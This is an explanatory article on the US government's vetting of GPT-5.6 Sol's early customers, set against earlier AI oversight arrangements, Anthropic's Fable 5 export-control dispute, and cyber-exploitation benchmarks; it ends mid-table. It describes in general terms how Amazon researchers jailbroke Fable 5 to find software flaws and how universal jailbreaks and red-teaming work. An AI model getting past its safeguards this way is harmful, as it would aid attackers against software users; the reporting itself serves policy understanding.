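# Government vetting of GPT-5.6 Sol's customers as a precedent for controlling frontier AI releases

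## How the government vetted GPT-5.6 Sol's customers

GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched it on 26 June 2026, only about 20 organisations could use it. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI to hold back the public release on security grounds, and officials were reviewing the names of the customers who would get the model first. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July.

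The people involved disagree about what to call the review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government was "approving" customers, but the White House later denied that it had approved anything. "Customer vetting" is a neutral name for the review, and OpenAI's term, "limited preview", fits the thirteen days it lasted.

On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to frontier models before release, but officials had not yet drawn it up when the government made its request to OpenAI. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two best models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The request to OpenAI, by contrast, came before the model's launch. Axios reported in *Trump administration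 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model at that stage.

### The model and the worry about it

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 26 June, describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, cheap one. Customers in the preview could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, or through the API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model and receive its answers. ChatGPT did not offer the new models during the preview. Quartz (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, added that customers could also use them through Amazon's Bedrock, a platform on which businesses rent AI models.

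The limits covered all three models, including the two that were not at the frontier. OpenAI has not explained why, but its risk ratings may be the reason. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the public release, rates Sol, Terra and Luna as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the top rating, "Critical". OpenAI had never before given a "High" rating in any risk category to the smaller, faster models in a family.

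The government's stated concern was cybersecurity. A model that helps owners find and repair flaws in their software can also help attackers find those flaws. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that any model that capable would get the same treatment. CNN's source said, in a story that Hiru News republished, that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos.

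Developers try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by running filters that block dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Officials considering GPT-5.6 had a recent jailbreak in mind. According to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a newsletter from the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety, the order against Anthropic reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Officials used testing to find out whether GPT-5.6's safeguards would hold, and customer vetting to decide who should have the model before that was known.

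### From the staff meeting to the preview

OpenAI had told officials about GPT-5.6 well before the request. By 26 June it had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). These contacts began before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI had thought a staggered release might be necessary, but it had not foreseen that the government would have to approve each customer or that the model would launch with only about 20 customers.

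Two White House offices made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. The Commerce Department was also involved. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. If that account is right, not everyone who expected to be consulted was satisfied after a month of previews.

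Reports differ on whether Altman told his staff the news on 24 or 25 June, probably because he told them twice. The Information, the technology news site that first reported the story, dates a question-and-answer session with employees to Wednesday 24 June and a written memo to Thursday 25 June. Shorter accounts combine the two. Babu's Thursday summary for Reuters mentions both but doesn't give a separate day for either.

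At the session, Altman said that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, and that this was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. In the memo, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" throughout the preview, and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if nothing went wrong. He also wrote that the company had told the government this arrangement was not its preferred long-term approach.

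OpenAI made the public announcement on Friday 26 June. It wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. In the same paragraph, it objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it went along because it saw this as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It also told Axios that the government supported a broad release soon, barring any concerns in the additional testing period. The public release therefore had no fixed date and depended on tests that had not finished.

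### Names and feedback

That Friday, OpenAI's executives told reporters that the company had drawn up a list of customers and sent it to the government, which gave feedback on the names. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a WIRED report, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, both give this account. Customers who cleared this process could start using the models at once. OpenAI planned to widen the group the following week and, according to WIRED, to include some international partners.

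OpenAI's own descriptions differ on how much power the government had in this exchange. Altman's memo described officials "approving access customer by customer", which means they decided on each name. The announcement, a day later, referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, that means OpenAI told officials who had the model, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI needed their approval. The executives' word, "feedback", could mean anything from a passing remark to a veto.

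No case of officials objecting to a customer is public, so it is unclear whether the government's feedback was advisory or binding. The feedback was advisory if OpenAI admitted any customer over an objection, but if it dropped every customer officials objected to, the government was in effect deciding who got the model.

The memo is probably better evidence than the announcement of how OpenAI understood its position. Altman was writing to employees who had to carry out the plan, and he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to them. The announcement's audience included the administration, whose own executive order ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, so OpenAI had reason to word it carefully. The memo is weaker evidence of how officials saw their role. They may have thought they were giving an opinion that OpenAI was free to ignore.

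The press mostly used the stronger wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government individually approved the partners' names, and Roytburg and Nolan wrote that customers needed government clearance. These reports rely on Altman's memo or on what OpenAI told reporters, so they are not independent confirmation. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, overstated the government's role by describing the users as "selected" by it. In every first-hand account, OpenAI proposed the names and officials responded to them.

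The government has said little publicly about the vetting. The White House did not immediately reply to WIRED, and an official told CNN only that the administration continued to "collaborate with frontier AI labs" on shared approaches to the technology. Almost everything known about the vetting therefore comes from the company subject to it or from people who spoke anonymously.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. The government published no criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was checking for foreign ownership, weak security, a suspicious line of business or something else. OpenAI's executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers, which may mean that they did not know or that they were not free to tell. It is also unclear which office read the list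 and whether officials turned anyone down.

It is also unclear whether the list grew. OpenAI expected to add customers in the week after 26 June, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, still put the number at about 20 on 8 July, and Quartz did the same a day later. The expansion may never have happened, but it is just as possible that reporters repeated the original figure because nobody had given them a newer one.

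Outsiders besides the 20 had also used the model. When GPT-5.6 reached the public, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) collected opinions from named early testers. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, said he had been testing it for months. Theo Browne of the chatbot platform T3 Chat mentioned a time when "we lost access to 5.6", but did not say why. The government's request could explain the loss, but so could the ordinary end of a test. If the request was the cause, the vetting took the model away from some people who already had it, as well as delaying it for others.

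### Testing and the public release

The government kept testing the model while the chosen customers used it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, did the testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions as they came up, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. Quartz and Stan describe CAISI's role similarly, but both relied on earlier reporting, so the detail comes from one unnamed source. Altman confirmed the general point on 9 July, when he said the government was testing new models and looking for potential problems.

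CAISI's tests and findings are not public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the work of five outside evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, the security firm Irregular, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. It does not mention CAISI, so readers can learn more from it about the British government's testing than about the American government's. The card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, did have a section on a cyber evaluation by CAISI, according to its contents page. The American government's testing therefore dropped out of the public record when it began to affect a release date. There may be a harmless reason, such as classified methods or results that were not ready to publish.

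OpenAI was running its own tests over the same weeks. Four private firms had been attacking the model's safeguards since 3 June, three weeks before Altman told his staff about the request. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for them automatically, and told reporters on 26 June that human testers would continue for another two weeks. In the system card published with the preview, OpenAI also promised to keep testing while it worked towards broader availability.

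This overlap makes it hard to say what the government's review changed. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration, but he did not detail them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). OpenAI credits none of the safeguards in the final system card to the government. Some of the changes may have addressed officials' concerns, but OpenAI would have made others anyway in response to the firms' findings, since it had hired them to find weaknesses it could repair.

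Meanwhile, the administration was easing its restrictions on Anthropic. On 26 June, the day the OpenAI preview began, it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and the model was back in use worldwide on 1 July. The Center for AI Safety also cited a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approval process for models, with CAISI and the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, expected to set and monitor the standards. That process was not yet in place when officials finished reviewing GPT-5.6.

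They finished on Tuesday 7 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, a description the White House disputed. Late that night OpenAI announced on X that all three models would go public on Thursday (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). A thread on the company's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the time as 10 a.m. Pacific. Access opened in ChatGPT and Codex on 9 July, very close to Altman's guess of a couple of weeks, though it could take up to 24 hours to reach everyone (Android Authority, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, 2026).

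In the CNBC interview that day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". The officials he named were Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. According to Quartz's summary of his account, federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Altman also gave a commercial reason for accepting the scrutiny, arguing that a company that wants to sell a powerful model widely has to be confident in its safety claims, or the world will "get uncomfortable very fast".

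He was speaking on launch day about officials who would also be looking at his next model, so he had good reason to be gracious. He said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He guessed that the next model would go through much more smoothly now that OpenAI knew how the process worked.

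## Earlier arrangements between AI developers and the US government

OpenAI had several arrangements with the US government before the vetting of GPT-5.6, which Altman called the company's "first time through it", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Since 2023, OpenAI and its rivals had promised the government safety tests, been required to send it reports, and let its experts try out models before release. The companies could still choose when to release a model and to whom. Officials began to get involved in choosing users in April 2026, with an Anthropic model. By the time they made their request to OpenAI, they had also forced two released models off the market.

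### Promises, reports and tests

On 21 July 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (White House, 2023) contains eight promises. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The testers were to check, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about such risks with governments and each other, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and to publish reports on what each major new model could do.

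Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and anything else on the market in mid-2023. The commitments did not give the government a copy of any model or a say in its release. The law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes them as non-binding. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, pointed out that they left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. A company that fell short of its promises risked little beyond embarrassment. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

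Biden made part of this compulsory on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Secretary had to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model that could also do serious harm (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, the results of red-team tests, and anything done to improve those results. Until officials set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

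The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 set no penalty of its own, but a company that withheld a report would have been breaking a legal duty. Republicans and the industry saw this use of the Act as an overreach at the time, according to Axios. The duty was milder than customer vetting in one respect, because section 4.2 required a company to report its test results but not to wait for an answer before releasing the model. A company could also tell from its own computing records whether the duty applied, because the threshold was published.

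President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* attributes the repeal to a different order that he issued on the fourth day of his term. The essay's larger point, which holds for either date, is that the administration discarded a scheme for collecting red-team results that would have alerted it to the kind of risk it was reacting to by June 2026.

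The government could still test models, because it had separate agreements with the developers. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service also notes that they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

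The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI, which later tested GPT-5.6. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the priorities of Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the president's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. NIST described the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements".

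When OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6, the government already had a routine for examining unreleased models, but its capacity was modest. Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million and needed $84 million a year to do what the AI Action Plan asked of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. That instruction may help explain why OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 doesn't mention CAISI, although it reportedly applied to CAISI's publications, not OpenAI's.

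### Who may use a dangerous model

The first important limit on users in 2026 was Anthropic's own decision. On 7 April, the company unveiled Mythos Preview and gave it only to a small group of companies it had picked, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would have put critical infrastructure at risk.

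The Information likened OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 to this launch. The two were much alike for customers, since a few large organisations had the model and nobody else could buy it. But Anthropic had chosen to limit access for as long as it thought necessary, while OpenAI accepted a limit that it publicly said it disliked and wanted to end within weeks.

Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). Officials told the company they disagreed with the plan. The Edge Singapore reported that an administration official confirmed this on the night of 29 April, the day the Journal's story appeared.

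The officials feared that the model's abilities would get into the wrong hands. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers while still serving the government, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains. The government was therefore a user of Mythos as well as its overseer, and it had an interest in keeping other users out. Anthropic rejected the concern about computing power. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement to Axios, which also described the talks with officials about adding organisations as collaborative (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

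Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment and no thresholds for deciding when to do so. He wrote that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

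Anthropic's relationship with the administration was already very poor. In February, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge later concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). By late April, the White House was trying to mend relations, partly because federal agencies wanted Mythos. Anthropic therefore had a recent example of how the administration might respond if it refused, and something to gain if it agreed. A developer on better terms with the administration might have found the same request easier to refuse.

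OpenAI restricted a model of its own at about the same time. Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders", and that OpenAI would work with the government and "the entire ecosystem" on access to it. This limit was narrower than the one OpenAI accepted in June, because the ordinary GPT-5.5 was publicly available. With GPT-5.6, even the cheap Luna model was off limits to the public. Altman's announcement also didn't describe officials reviewing users' names.

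### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Mythos was part of the reason for Trump's order of 2 June, according to the Brennan Center. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict the order should be. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed text with a draft from May that Trump had rejected. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30. The other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies had to consult.

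*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out its rules on frontier models in Section 3. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing process and a procedure for access. The deadline was therefore 1 August, well after GPT-5.6's release.

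The order called for a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order contains no figure like Biden's 10²⁶ operations that a company could check for itself, so in practice the company has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

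The access procedure was to be a voluntary framework, designed together with the developers. Under it, a developer would be able to do three things:

1. It could ask the government whether a model it was developing counted as a covered frontier model.
2. It could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
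3. It could work with the government to select the trusted partners that would get early access.

The order's 30-day period ends when the first partners outside the government receive the model, although summaries often describe it as running until public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' stage lasts, what has to happen before everyone else can have the model, or who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

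GPT-5.6 followed this sequence closely, even though it was released before the framework existed. Officials saw the model first, then the chosen partners, then the public. The order describes early access as a way to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, which suggests choosing partners who can put the model to good use, but the officials who reviewed OpenAI's list never explained what they were looking for. They had also asked OpenAI to hold back the public release, which section 3 does not provide for.

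Section 3 ends with a disclaimer, clause (c), that the section must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. People usually mean this clause when they say the order rules out licensing, but it covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 of the order leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, and it gives companies no right that they could enforce in court. A developer who believed that officials were in effect requiring permission could not sue on the basis of clause (c) alone.

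The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks. The Brennan Center wrote that if the 30 days ran out while the two sides still disagreed, developers could apparently go ahead, but would know that they might suffer legal and financial retaliation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used powers that the order had not changed, in a way that showed what legal retaliation could look like.

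### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times without objection. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, British government testers and private organisations in the weeks before the launch, and that together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

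Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

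The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market all along and used export controls to remove it. Events earlier that day support this reading, since officials had asked Anthropic to pull the model before they mentioned foreign nationals in a formal order. In the Commerce Department's letter, Lutnick gave a reason that fits export controls better. He wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters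 report relayed by Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The two explanations are compatible, because if officials feared that Chinese or Russian agents could get past Fable's safeguards through an ordinary account, they had a reason to want Fable closed to everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities and which no tester had yet found. It argued that if officials recalled models over every narrow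 jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release. If the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding, the source said, "this would have never happened". According to Transformer, an official gave Axios a reason less related to the jailbreak: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

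If the jailbreak was the problem, Anthropic could solve it with a better filter, but no change to the model would have been enough if the government needed time to protect its own computers.

Most of the technical evidence favours Anthropic, which also supplied most of it. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that in tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Anthropic found that every model it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also shown the Amazon report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, but she had her own professional reputation to protect. She told Axios that the government's response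 was "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked only the kind of question a defender would ask.

Even if Anthropic was right about the severity of this jailbreak, officials could reasonably have worried about the next one. Within days of the launch, Amazon had got past safeguards that Anthropic called its strongest ever. Those safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of a model that Anthropic considered better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic had warned at the launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and had built several layers of defence for that reason. The two sides had no common scale for judging how bad a jailbreak was. One source told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

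Anthropic and the government worked on the problem for more than two weeks. The company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It found that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If CAISI did say this of the old safeguards, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of them than the 12 June order implied.

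The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments built on work Anthropic was already doing.

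Lutnick announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported. On 7 July, the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6. The difference in wording may reflect the companies' legal positions. The Commerce Department had formally restricted Fable and had to lift the restriction before Anthropic could restore access for everyone, whereas OpenAI was under no published order. In practice, both companies waited for officials to finish before releasing their models.

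### GPT-5.6 beside the earlier cases

The table compares the arrangements on five points. A "limit" is a restriction on who may have a model or when. The first three arrangements set no limits, so their entries in the second column show who sought the promises, reports or tests.

| Arrangement | Who proposed it | What it controlled | Legal basis | Published criteria | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
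| White House commitments, July 2023 | White House, with seven companies | Information and testing | None; voluntary | Yes: models beyond the 2023 frontier | Embarrassment |
| Biden's reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Government | Information | Defense Production Act | Yes: 10²⁶ operations | Breach of a legal duty |
| Testing agreements, from August 2024 | Government and companies | Testing | Memoranda, non-binding in 2024 | No: "major new models" | None stated |
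| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Users | None needed | No | Does not apply |
| Request not to widen Mythos access, April 2026 | White House | Users | None cited | No | Worse relations with the government |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, spring 2026 | OpenAI | Users | None needed | Only "critical cyber defenders" | Does not apply |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3, June 2026 | Government | Testing and early users | Executive order; voluntary | No: classified benchmark | None stated |
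| Export-control directive, 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Users: foreign nationals, in effect everyone | Export-control powers | No | Breach of a legal order |
| GPT-5.6 limited preview, 26 June 2026 | White House offices | Testing and users | None cited | No | None stated; the action against Anthropic was two weeks old |

The closest match to the GPT-5.6 arrangement is the April request about Mythos. In both cases the White House cited no legal power, published no criteria, and wanted fewer organisations to have the model than the developer did. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's in June. That contrast applies to the June export-control directive but not to the April request, which Anthropic was, on paper, just as free to refuse.

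Axios claimed that the government had never before "preemptively asked" an American AI company to restrict a model's launch. That is literally true. Anthropic had already launched Mythos Preview, on its own restrictive terms, when officials objected to the expansion. The directive of 12 June also came after a launch, and it was an order, not a request. But GPT-5.6 was not the first American model whose spread the government had tried to limit in advance, because the White House objected before the 70 organisations on Anthropic's list could get Mythos. Hashim wrote at the time that this might be the government's first decision about who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities.

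Even the narrow claim is somewhat uncertain, because it can only cover requests that became public. CAISI had tested advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026, and officials could have privately asked a developer to hold one back.

Two features of the GPT-5.6 case have no clear parallel in the April request. The White House's request to OpenAI delayed a product meant for the public, whereas its objection in April affected about 70 organisations, because Anthropic had no plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Officials also reviewed a list of GPT-5.6 customers and commented on individual names, whereas in April they reportedly opposed the expansion as a whole.

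## The case that it was a voluntary security measure

A White House official made this case in July, when the preview was about to end. A source had told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. The official disputed that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. The official also cited Executive Order 14409 as a bar on mandatory licensing, although the order's disclaimer covers only what its section 3 authorises.

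The statement seems to contradict Altman's memo about officials approving each customer. Both can be true if the official meant legal permission. Two White House offices asked for a smaller launch, and OpenAI agreed. Similarly, a newspaper editor may hold a story for a week because officials warn that it would endanger an agent, but this doesn't mean newspapers need a licence to print. The comparison assumes that the editor can refuse without fearing retaliation, which is the hardest part to establish for OpenAI. If OpenAI did agree freely, the remaining question is whether officials had a good reason to ask.

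### The reason for a smaller launch

The source who told Axios about GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability denied that officials had become stricter in general, and said they were handling all "models of that caliber" this way to make sure the developers' safeguards were good enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters story, adds that officials had military misuse in mind as well as cyberattacks.

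The security argument for limiting access is that defenders need a head start. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's developer has to write a fix, test it and get millions of people to install it. An attacker with the same model needs only one working exploit and a target that hasn't updated. If both get the model at the same time, the attacker may well be quicker. A few weeks of limited access let the developer start earlier, if it is among the customers.

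Limited access also makes a weak safeguard easier to repair. When Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak in Fable 5, the public already had the model. If one of 20 known organisations had found a similar jailbreak in GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have fixed it before the public launch. On this view, the preview was a mild alternative to what had just happened to Anthropic.

Customers also have reason to prefer a restriction before launch, because they haven't yet built anything on the model. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, had long prepared for foreign governments to block the best models without warning. Gomez concludes that companies shouldn't depend on foreign providers in the first place, which is also good for Cohere's business.

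OpenAI agreed that defenders should get a head start, but it thought a wide release was the way to give them one. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the preview, OpenAI wrote that current models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access helped defenders more than attackers. It warned that this opportunity might narrow as models improved.

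Officials could accept all of that and still want a limited preview, because if the defenders' advantage is temporary, it makes sense to give the model first to the people who will use the time best. It is hard to judge whether the vetting did this, because OpenAI never named the 20 organisations. Companies that maintain widely used software could have protected many people with early access to Sol, but a bank or a retailer could have done little beyond securing its own systems.

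### How close GPT-5.6 came to Mythos

The comparison with Mythos rests mainly on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get toward turning a known flaw into an attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. The grading software checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. Its score is the share of the 16 capabilities it shows in at least one attempt, averaged over the 41 flaws.

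In May, the paper that introduced the test, *ExploitBench* (2026), reported that public models could not reliably build the components needed to escape V8's sandbox, which contains the damage from a flaw. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview could, and the paper predicted that public models would catch up. On 26 June, OpenAI described Sol as "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens, the units of text a model produces. It published exact scores on 9 July in its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The table also includes two other tests from that announcement. In SEC-Bench Pro, models must find and trigger flaws in JavaScript engines from limited information, and the capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles.

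| Model | ExploitBench | SEC-Bench Pro | Capture the flag | Public on 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 78% | No figure | No figure | No |
| Mythos Preview | 74.2% | No figure | No figure | No |
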